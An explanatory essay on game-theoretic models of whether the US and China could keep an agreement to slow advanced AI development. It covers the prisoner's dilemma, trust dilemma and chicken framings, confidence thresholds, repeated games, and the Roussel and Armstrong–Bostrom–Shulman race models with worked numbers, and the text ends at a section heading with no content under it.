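# Game-theoretic models of AI coordination between two rival powers: when cooperation holds and when it breaks down

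## The problem and the game theory it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others decide. Military strategists began using it after the Second World War. Researchers now use it to study whether two rival states, usually the United States and China, could agree to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI systems, and whether either would keep such an agreement.

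The question is hard because the US and Chinese governments have reason to fear both losing an AI race and the race's result. In June 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China's getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Five months later, according to the Chinese state news agency, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). By then the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on such dangers. Each regards AI as a strategic advantage, but each could also suffer a cyberattack or an unintended crisis set off by an autonomous system (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

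An agreement might limit training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), compute (the chips and data centres that run those computations), or only the deployment of AI. Trump and Xi reached an understanding in November 2026 that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. It restricts use and leaves both countries free to compete, as Bessent stressed in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Much of the theory concerns a more ambitious halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states could police such a halt because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres. They expect control of AI in general to fail because its military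 and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart.

In the models, a state races when it advances AI capability as fast as possible and accepts less safety. It can hold back either by pausing, which stops capability advances but may let safety research continue, or by pacing itself, which means advancing no faster than safety progress allows. A breakout is a secret advance by one side while the other keeps to the agreement.

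### One table, three games

The simplest model has two players, states A and B. Each has two strategies, or plans of action, which are to hold back or to race, and each chooses without knowing the other's choice. A payoff is a number for how much a state values an outcome, counting everything it cares about, including its security and the danger from AI that nobody controls. A state's payoff is T if it races while its rival holds back (the value of a breakout), C if both hold back, R if both race, and S if it holds back while its rival races. The table below uses T = 5, C = 4, R = 2 and S = 0, and each cell gives A's payoff first.

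| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Game theorists say that racing *dominates* holding back because it is better for A in both cases. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 4 if both had held back.

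This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that had recruited mathematicians to think about military strategy. Its defining feature is the ordering T > C > R > S. (The letters differ in most of the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), for instance, writes R for the "reward" of mutual cooperation and P for the "punishment" of mutual defection, which are C and R here.)

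An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in the table, because a state that switched to restraint alone would drop from 2 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could go from 4 to 5 by racing. An equilibrium is stable, but it may be worse for every player than some other outcome.

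If T falls from 5 to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, the ordering becomes C > T > R > S. A breakout might be worth less because a state that wins in a hurry cannot control what it has built, or because its rival attacks before the project is finished. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by racing, so mutual restraint has become an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too. This game is a trust dilemma, also known as the stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to hunt stag if and only if the other does. In the simplest version, the hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2004) also allows a variant in which a hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunts stag, which puts T above R, as in this game.

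A third ordering, T > C > S > R, gives the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Here a mutual race is the worst outcome, worse than holding back while the rival races. A state might rank the outcomes this way if it thought that two hurried projects would very probably end in catastrophe but that one might not. With T = 5, C = 4, S = 2 and R = 0, a state does best to hold back if its rival races (2 rather than 0) and to race if its rival holds back (5 rather than 4).

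| Game | Ordering | Example (T, C, R, S) | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | 5, 4, 2, 0 | race | race | both race |
| Trust dilemma | C > T > R > S | 3, 4, 2, 0 | hold back | race | both hold back; both race |
| Chicken | T > C > S > R | 5, 4, 0, 2 | race | hold back | A alone races; B alone races |

The equilibria listed are those in which each state picks one course outright and does not leave the choice to chance.

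Given that both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, the three games differ in whether T is greater than C and whether R is greater than S. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about one of these comparisons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) responds to critics who argue that racing is the dominant strategy because a United States that stopped while China continued would fall behind. But falling behind shows only that R is greater than S, which is also true in a trust dilemma. For racing to be dominant, T must also be greater than C, meaning that a state prefers racing even when it is certain that its rival has stopped.

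The games also differ in how much a government has to know. In a prisoner's dilemma it needs to know only its own payoffs, because racing is best whatever the rival wants or does. In a trust dilemma it must also judge what the rival wants, and both will race if even one of them prefers a breakout to mutual restraint. Suppose A values a breakout at 5 and B values it at 3. A will race regardless. B would prefer mutual restraint, but it can predict that A will race, so it races too and both end up with 2. The result is the same if A also values a breakout at 3 but B believes A's figure is 5.

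Such beliefs can affect what states do even when they are wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts, based on China's public statements and conduct, that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, but warns that China may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold.

### How much confidence restraint requires

In a trust dilemma, then, everything turns on how likely a state thinks it is that the rival will hold back. Call that probability q. Holding back pays C with probability q and S otherwise, so its expected payoff is qC + (1 − q)S. Racing has an expected payoff of qT + (1 − q)R. Holding back is the better choice when

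q(C − T) > (1 − q)(R − S),

and solving for q gives the least confidence that will do:

q* = (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S)).

With T = 3, C = 4, R = 2 and S = 0, the required confidence is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. At that level, racing and holding back both have an expected payoff of 8/3, and below it a state does better to race. A state loses R − S if it holds back while its rival races, and C − T if it races while its rival holds back. The required confidence is high when the first loss is large relative to the second.

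Two-thirds confidence that the other side will cooperate is a lot to ask of rivals. A state with no idea what the other will do might treat cooperation and racing as equally likely. It would then race, because the expected payoff is 2.5 from racing and 2 from cooperating. Game theorists call mutual racing the *risk-dominant* equilibrium when, as here, T + R > C + S. A still more cautious state, which compared only the worst outcome of each choice, would race in every trust dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this rule suits games of pure conflict better, since there the opponent is trying to harm you. In a stag hunt, the other player may be happy to see you do well.

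Other payoffs give a much lower threshold. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0 (reading the column player's number first, as their argument requires), which puts q* at 1/9. The critical level of confidence depends on C − T and R − S, so it falls when a breakout is worth much less than mutual restraint, or when restraining while the rival races is little worse than a mutual race. Katzke and Futerman instead infer that the checks on an agreement could be far from perfect because q* falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing, C − R, widens. A wider gap does not always have that effect. If C = 10, T = 9, R = 2 and S = 0, mutual restraint is better than mutual racing by 8 points, compared with 2 in the earlier example where q* was 2/3, but q* is unchanged because the value of a breakout has risen along with that of mutual restraint.

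In a prisoner's dilemma, no degree of confidence makes holding back the better choice. With T = 5, for example, the formula gives q* = 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

Dominance is a relation between payoffs, so it holds either for every value of q or not at all. It is therefore a mistake to say, as people often do, that racing "dominates" once the chance of cooperation falls below some level. A state in a trust dilemma that puts q at one half has good reason to race, but racing is only its best reply to what it believes, and better information could lead it to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman correctly describe the condition for racing as the probability of cooperation dropping below a critical level. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if America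 does not, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it put the chance of China's going ahead at 5%, it would hold back, even though its values were the same.

The right policy depends on which game the two powers are in. If racing is the dominant strategy, inspections that only reassure each side are useless, and an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance through penalties. In a trust dilemma, reassurance may be enough. In chicken, it can do harm by strengthening a state's reason to race. With the chicken payoffs above, a state should race once it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back.

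### What repetition adds

So far each state has chosen only once, but real rivals choose repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier choices. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash commented that the experiment had not tested the single game. He described a strategy, now known as GRIM, of cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting for good. This strategy can sustain cooperation when the game has no fixed end.

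Suppose both states follow GRIM in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to the next round relative to the present one. It may express impatience, or the chance that there will be a next round; the algebra is the same. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which sums to C/(1 − δ). A breach brings T once and R in every later round, worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

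δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

In the example this is (5 − 4) / (5 − 2), or 1/3. The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating, and the denominator is how far the cheater's payoff falls afterwards. The threat is credible because mutual racing is an equilibrium of the single game, so neither state would want to stop racing alone once trust had gone.

Patience above the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain, because racing in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the states are. Suppose each state must choose between GRIM and always racing, with δ at 1/2, and take the discounted average of its payoffs. Two GRIM players get 4 each. A state that always races gets 3.5 against GRIM and 2 against another state that always races, while GRIM gets 1 against a state that always races. Repetition has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which a state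 needs to be at least 2/3 confident, as before, that its rival will play GRIM. The required confidence falls as the states give more weight to the future, reaching about one in ten when δ is 0.9.

The result depends on future rounds in which a breach can be punished. If both sides know which round is the last, they will race in it, since no punishment can follow. Then nothing they do in the round before can affect the last one, so they race there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people cooperate through most of a long game of known length and stop only near the end, which suggests that they don't reason as far ahead as the argument requires. For AI, the more serious difficulty is a breach that itself ends the game. Katzke and Futerman adopt racing advocates' assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage.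 A state with such an advantage need not fear that its rival will race in the next round. If a breach yields T in every round from then on instead of once, no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile.

How quickly the other side notices and responds to cheating matters even where no single breach is decisive. The example assumes this takes one round. If it takes two, the cheater collects T twice, and the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.58.

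### Three meanings of "simulating" a race

Researchers who say that they have simulated an AI race may have done any of three quite different things.

Some researchers have solved a model with chosen numbers, as the arithmetic above does on a small scale. Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They then calculate which combinations of racing and pausing are stable as other quantities vary. A calculation of this kind can show which outcomes are equilibria for given payoffs and where the boundary between them lies. It can also refute a general claim, such as that restraint is never in a state's interest. It cannot show that any real government has those payoffs. The first two games above differ only in whether T is 5 or 3, and no instrument exists for measuring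 T. The calculation is also not a claim about what the other player will do, as Roussel and colleagues say of their own framework.

Other researchers simulate many rounds on a computer, as Robert Axelrod did in his tournaments of the 1980s. Simulation is useful when there are too many strategies, or chance events interact in ways too complex, for algebra. It can show how a population of strategies fares over time and how often cooperation survives mistakes. But the researcher still chooses the numbers and the competing strategies, and a strategy that wins against one set of competitors may lose against another.

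In the remaining kind, people or language models play governments and companies. The players can make moves that nobody wrote into a payoff table, and they can fail to make the moves that theory recommends, as Flood and Dresher's colleagues did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study of role-played AI races, describes races between companies, between companies with state backing, and between states directly. Such games are useful for finding what a model has omitted. They are less reliable for estimating how often real governments would cooperate, because the players risk nothing and the scenario's writer has decided much of what the players can see. When language models play, the results are direct evidence only about language models, whose training text includes textbooks on the prisoner's dilemma.

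## One-shot games: race or pause

Analysts dispute whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, but both sides mostly agree that mutual restraint is better than mutual racing (C > R) and that a state whose rival is racing does better to race too (R > S). They disagree about whether a state would gain by racing against a rival that really had stopped (T > C).

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

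Advocates of racing usually argue from how bad it would be to come second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Katzke and Futerman, expects states with superintelligence to "wield complete dominance" over those without it. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes Hunter Ash's argument that the loser could not retaliate, because by then it would be too late to start building. Both claims are about S, the payoff from pausing while the rival races, but the dispute is about T, the payoff from racing while the rival pauses.

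*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a more careful argument. It models two countries developing AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less effort on managing risk. Exactly one of them gets there first. Being first is worth V and being second is worth v (the report uses different letters). If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x, less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm k, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

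The table gives the resulting payoffs, with an example in which V = 10, v = 2 and x = 1/4.

| Payoff | Formula | With k = 1 | With k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (accelerating alone) | (1 − x)V + xv − k | 7 | 5 |
| C (both at baseline) | (V + v)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| R (both accelerating) | (V + v)/2 − k | 5 | 3 |
| S (baseline against an accelerating rival) | xV + (1 − x)v − k | 3 | 1 |

Let g = (½ − x)(V − v), a country's expected gain from being faster than its rival. Then T − C = g − k and R − S = g, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when g is greater than k and a trust dilemma when k is greater than g. In the example g is 2, so raising the cost k from 1 to 3 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

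The prisoner's dilemma is plausible here because the country that accelerates collects all of g and does not count the harm to its rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the same split among companies, which find it profitable to deploy unverified AI agents because they keep the gains and society carries the risk. If the prize for being first is large and acceleration greatly improves the odds of winning it, k has to be very large before a government would hold back out of self-interest.

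In the RAND report, Abraham and colleagues call their model neutral and leave the reader to compare g with k. Despite the report's title, they do not claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but they expect incentives to favour acceleration until governments share an understanding of the risks and use it to build some means of coordination. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

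Under the RAND payoffs, q*, the confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint to show restraint itself, reduces to g/k when the cost k is greater than the gain from speed g. A country that puts k at 3 and g at 2 must be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. If it raises its estimate of k to 6, one-third is enough.

The model assumes that one accelerating country is enough to bring the full loss k on both, even if the careful country gets there first. Restraint therefore provides no safety against a rival that accelerates, so mutual racing is an equilibrium however large k is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger. It would become chicken if g were greater than k and the added danger were greater than g.

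### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the racing argument, including a decisive military advantage for the winner, and try to show that those same premises make racing not worth the risk. They describe three dangers that a state would have to survive to benefit from winning.

One danger of racing is war. An AI system that could disable a nuclear deterrent would threaten the existence of every rival nuclear power, so a rival would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. A state could escape this danger if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but a very large data centre is hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they thought they were winning, in which case the race would be so close that nobody could spare time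 for safety.

The state might also lose control of the system it built. To be decisive, the system would have to outclass every other AI system and every army, and Katzke and Futerman infer that its capabilities must have risen extremely fast. The state would then have little time to work out how to control it, and losing control of a system that can defeat any army would be more dangerous than losing control of a weaker one.

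Even if the state kept control of its AI, the company, project leader or part of the security services in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over its rivals. Winning the race might therefore end the liberal democracy that the United States had entered it to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that both powers would prefer that neither build superintelligence, so long as the chance of such outcomes is "non-negligible". A non-negligible chance isn't enough to support that conclusion, because people sensibly accept such risks for large enough prizes. The choice depends on how much a state would gain by defeating a rival that has already stopped. Their conclusion therefore rests mostly on their assumption of defensive realism, the view that states seek above all to survive. A state that wants only to survive would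 gain almost nothing from such a victory, so a modest risk would deter it. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake, or expects superintelligence to cure its citizens' diseases and make them rich, has more to gain from a breakout and could coherently accept the risk.

According to Roussel and colleagues, Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) also argues that the race is a trust dilemma, because racing maximises threats such as great-power war and loss of control.

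Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) build their case in *Against racing to AGI* in stages. They start from payoffs that an advocate of racing would accept and change one number at a time. They ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers, but the confidence that each stage would require shows how far the argument has progressed.

| Stage of the argument | T | C | R | S | Confidence required (q*) |
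|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of racing's advocates | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | no confidence is enough |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | no confidence is enough |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | certainty |
| Alternatives to racing reduce the risks | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum spend the longest part of their paper on the dangers of racing, but in the table those dangers only lower R from 2 to 1, which leaves racing dominant. The result changes at the last stage, where they raise C from 3 to 5 because cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, would limit the risks of AI. But some of the benefits they have in mind, such as joint safety research and agreed rules on testing, come from an agreement, so two states that each decided separately not to race would not get them.

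The case for a trust dilemma is stronger than the payoff tables show, because most of the dangers of racing should lower T as well as R. A state that races alone can also lose control of a system it built in a hurry or provoke an attack. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had lowered T for that reason, they could have reached a trust dilemma without raising C.

### Four worlds in one model

Roussel and colleagues build a model that can produce either of the two games, and ask how bad a catastrophe must be for restraint to be in a state's own interest. They start from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competing teams decide how much safety to give up. Roussel and colleagues give each state only two choices and allow a catastrophe to be worse than defeat.

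One state, the frontrunner, leads the other, the laggard, by a capability gap Δ. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

a logistic curve that starts at one half when the states are level and climbs towards 1 as the lead grows. The quantity σ is what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. When it is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory, and when it is large, a lead counts for less.

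Each state has a safety level s, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. If the winner raced, its system causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s, or 15%. Racing against a rival that has paused brings a gain in speed of

B = (1 − s)/σ,

which multiplies the racing state's odds of winning by e^B. In terms of probabilities, a state whose chance would otherwise be P has a chance of P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−B)) if it races alone and P / (P + (1 − P)e^B) if it alone pauses.

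Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs every state L, whoever caused it. State i, facing state j, therefore has an expected utility of

P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)L] + P(i loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)L].

Setting the expected utility of pausing equal to that of racing, and solving for L, gives the point at which a state changes its mind. Each state has two such thresholds, since its best choice may depend on what the rival does. With P now standing for the state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should pause alongside a pausing rival if

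L ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and it should pause even against a racing rival if

L ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

The two-state game has four thresholds, which divide the possibilities into four worlds. In *Preemption*, mutual racing is the only equilibrium. In *Trust*, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In *Safe Harmony*, mutual pausing is the only equilibrium.

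In this model, both states always prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Preemption is therefore a prisoner's dilemma whenever racing is dominant for both states, as it is when neither is ahead. Preemption also includes cases in which racing is dominant for only one state and the other's best response is to race too.

### A worked example

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and σ is 0.1. Then B is 1.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, and a state that pauses alone lowers its chance to 18%.

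If both states pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15L), which equals 0.5 when L is about 1.59. When L is below 1.59, racing is the dominant strategy. When L is above about 8.86, a state should pause whatever its rival does. Between these two values, each state should do what it expects the other to do.

With W = 1, a safe victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −L. A state with L = 1.59 therefore considers the drop from defeat to catastrophe about 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. A government that takes human extinction seriously would probably set L at least that high.

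When L is only just above the threshold, cooperation is possible in theory but would require more trust than rivals usually have. To cooperate, a state must be 79% confident that its rival will too when L is 2, 31% confident when L is 4 and 13% confident when L is 6.

The range moves a good deal when the other inputs change.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Racing is the only equilibrium | Trust decides | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
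|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | L below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | L above 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | L below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | L above 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | L below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | L above 5.91 |

Doubling σ halves the gain in speed, so a state gains less by racing and has less to fear from a rival that races. Both thresholds fall, the upper one by three-quarters. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 reduces the harm of losing, which lowers the lower threshold about as much as doubling σ does, but the upper one by less.

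The remaining world, Subversion, appears only when one state is clearly ahead. The next table again uses W = 1 and σ = 0.1, but now with one state ahead.

| Lead (Δ) | Frontrunner's chance if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | L below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | none | L above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | L below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | none | L above 4.31 |
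| 0.2 | 88% | L below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.56 | L above 3.56 |

With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner will probably win without hurrying, so it has little reason to accept a 15% risk. The laggard has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but 38% if it races alone, so it is the one that breaks the pause. Reassuring the laggard about the frontrunner's intentions would not help, since it already expects the frontrunner to pause. It would pause only if it feared catastrophe more or had less to lose by coming second.

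### How much the model can bear

When both states "pause" in this model, the contest goes on and one of them still wins, safely. That is closer to a careful race than to the moratorium in the title of the paper by Roussel and colleagues. This meaning of "pause" also explains why the model's result differs from Katzke and Futerman's. They suppose that a state regards domination by its rival as no better than losing control of AI. In the model, that means W = 1 and L = 0, and a state with those values races. Katzke and Futerman get a trust dilemma from the same values only because they take mutual restraint to mean that nobody builds superintelligence and so nobody loses.

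Suppose pausing meant a real halt. Let h be the value of a world in which neither state has superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is 1 and losing is 0. A state that broke the halt would have no competitor, so its payoff T would be 0.85 − 0.15L. If h is 0.9, as it might be for a state that cares mainly about survival, mutual restraint is an equilibrium even when L is 0. If h is 0.5, L must exceed 2.33, which is more than the original model requires. A state that halted while its rival raced would be certain to lose, so racing would always be the better reply to racing. Safe Harmony, the most optimistic region of the original model, would therefore disappear when the states are level, leaving trust as the best case. It exists in the original model because a state that has "paused" can still win the race and keep a reckless rival from winning.

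The 15% risk is an input too. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which the median forecast of human extinction is often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of outcomes on the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of control. These forecasts concern the arrival of advanced AI in general, whereas the model's input is the extra risk that comes from racing, assuming that pausing brings the risk down to zero. If that extra risk were 5%, the thresholds in the first example would be 2.93 and 5.16 instead of 1.59 and 8.86. They move in opposite directions because s determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it brings, although no evidence supports so exact a link between the two.

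In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures how much a lead, or a burst of speed, affects who wins. They present it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their equations assume that somebody always builds it. Adding a chance that nobody could would shrink the gains and losses of every option in the same proportion, so the thresholds would not change. The model therefore doesn't show that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more likely.

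The game is also played only once, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that in a longer game, a state would pause until getting ahead of its rival was worth more than further safety work.

Their most ambitious claim is that the world is moving towards the region where a pause is stable, because governments increasingly perceive a high L. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit later that year, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but L measures how bad a catastrophe would be *relative to the value of winning*, and a government can found a safety institute and still want very much to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point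 out that in July 2025 the US government published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

Little of this evidence concerns China's leaders, whose values matter just as much. If American leaders came to put L at 4 while China's stayed at 1, both states would still race in the first example. Racing would be China's dominant strategy, and the United States would pause alone only if its own L reached 8.86.

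### Would winning be decisive?

Both camps' arguments depend on how large the winner's advantage is, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it is as large as racing's advocates suppose. If AI improves gradually, a small lead may not be enough. A state with a system at level 30 might have a decisive advantage over a rival stuck at level 15, but not over one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics may limit how fast even a very clever AI could get them built.

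A large lead would also be hard to keep. Followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers. A rival that could not catch up might resort to sabotage or missile strikes.

Those who expect a decisive lead reply that an intelligence explosion could produce one. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps build the next one faster, and a lead of a few months could become enormous before anyone had time to copy, steal or bomb the leader's systems. Gradual progress in the past would then be a poor guide to the future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for the sake of argument that such an explosion is likely, but answer that it would also make loss of control more likely,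 and that a state that no longer controls its AI has no advantage over anyone.

This answer lowers the value of a breakout, but it abandons part of the original objection, since a lead could still be decisive for a state that kept control of its AI. The state that comes second would still be at the mercy of either its rival or its rival's runaway AI, so S stays as low as the advocates of racing said it was. A state that doubts its rival's restraint therefore has as much reason to race as before.

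In the model of Roussel and colleagues, this dispute is about the value of W. With evenly matched states, a 15% risk and σ at 0.1, mutual pausing is an equilibrium for any L, even zero, once W falls below about 0.39. Together, the two lines of criticism appear to undermine the case for racing whether or not winning is decisive. If it is, the race is too dangerous, as Katzke and Futerman argue, and if it is not, there is too little to win.

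Racing can still be the dominant strategy, because an advantage might be worth having and yet come too gradually to provoke a war or outpace the engineers trying to keep control. If W is 0.3 and the risk from racing is 1%, for example, racing is dominant for any L below 0.43. A state could then have reason to race without believing in superintelligence or world domination, as long as it thinks that being ahead is useful and that hurrying is fairly safe.

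## Contests in which each side chooses how much safety to give up

A government in a race can skip a week of testing or a year of it. Some models therefore let each side choose any level of safety, and predict the level rivals will settle on. Most of these models derive from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, published as a technical report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016.

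### How the race works

In one model, several teams (companies or states) compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

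A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Enmity in this sense also reflects how much a state fears disaster. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state loses W if its rival wins and L if there is a catastrophe. Rescaling the payoffs gives e = W/(1 + L). When the winner takes everything (W = 1), a state with L = 0 has an enmity of 1, and one with L = 4 has an enmity of 0.2, however much it dislikes its rival.

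The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by dropping all precautions while the strongest keeps them. If µ is 5, dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. With two teams, each can be worked out in a few lines.

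Suppose neither team knows either team's capability. Both then choose the same safety level s, and each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when es/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e), or 1 (full safety) if µ/(2e) exceeds 1.

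If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams cut safety the most, because lowering its own safety hurts a team only if it wins, and weak teams rarely win. Stronger teams know this and cut their own safety to stay ahead.

When the teams know both capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between them. The weaker team could draw level by setting its safety Δ below the leader's safety, s. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ to the weaker team, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as s = Δ/e, at which the weaker team gains nothing by overtaking it.

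If two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and µ and e are both 1, the stronger team wins regardless of what the teams know. But the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either capability, 60% if each knows only its own, and 70% if each knows both. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the chances are 50%, 55% and 20%. Full knowledge is by far the safest in this second example because the leader knows it is far enough ahead to be cautious.

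The next table averages over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |

Ignorance is always safest, but the table shows that whether private or full knowledge is more dangerous depends on enmity and µ. At maximum enmity, full knowledge is at least as dangerous as private knowledge, and more dangerous once µ is above 1. At lower enmity, private knowledge is often the most dangerous of the three. With e at 0.5, for instance, it is the most dangerous until µ reaches about 1.67. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.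 They note the exception at lower enmity, but it deserves more weight than they give it, because a government that dreads a catastrophe has a low e.

At any positive level of enmity, full knowledge becomes the most dangerous setting once µ is large enough. With private knowledge, a disaster requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ². With full knowledge, the teams need only be close in capability, and the chance of that falls more slowly, as 1/µ.

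A treaty could not restore total ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to it, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Governments that already track their own progress can in practice choose only between secrecy and openness.

### Adding more teams

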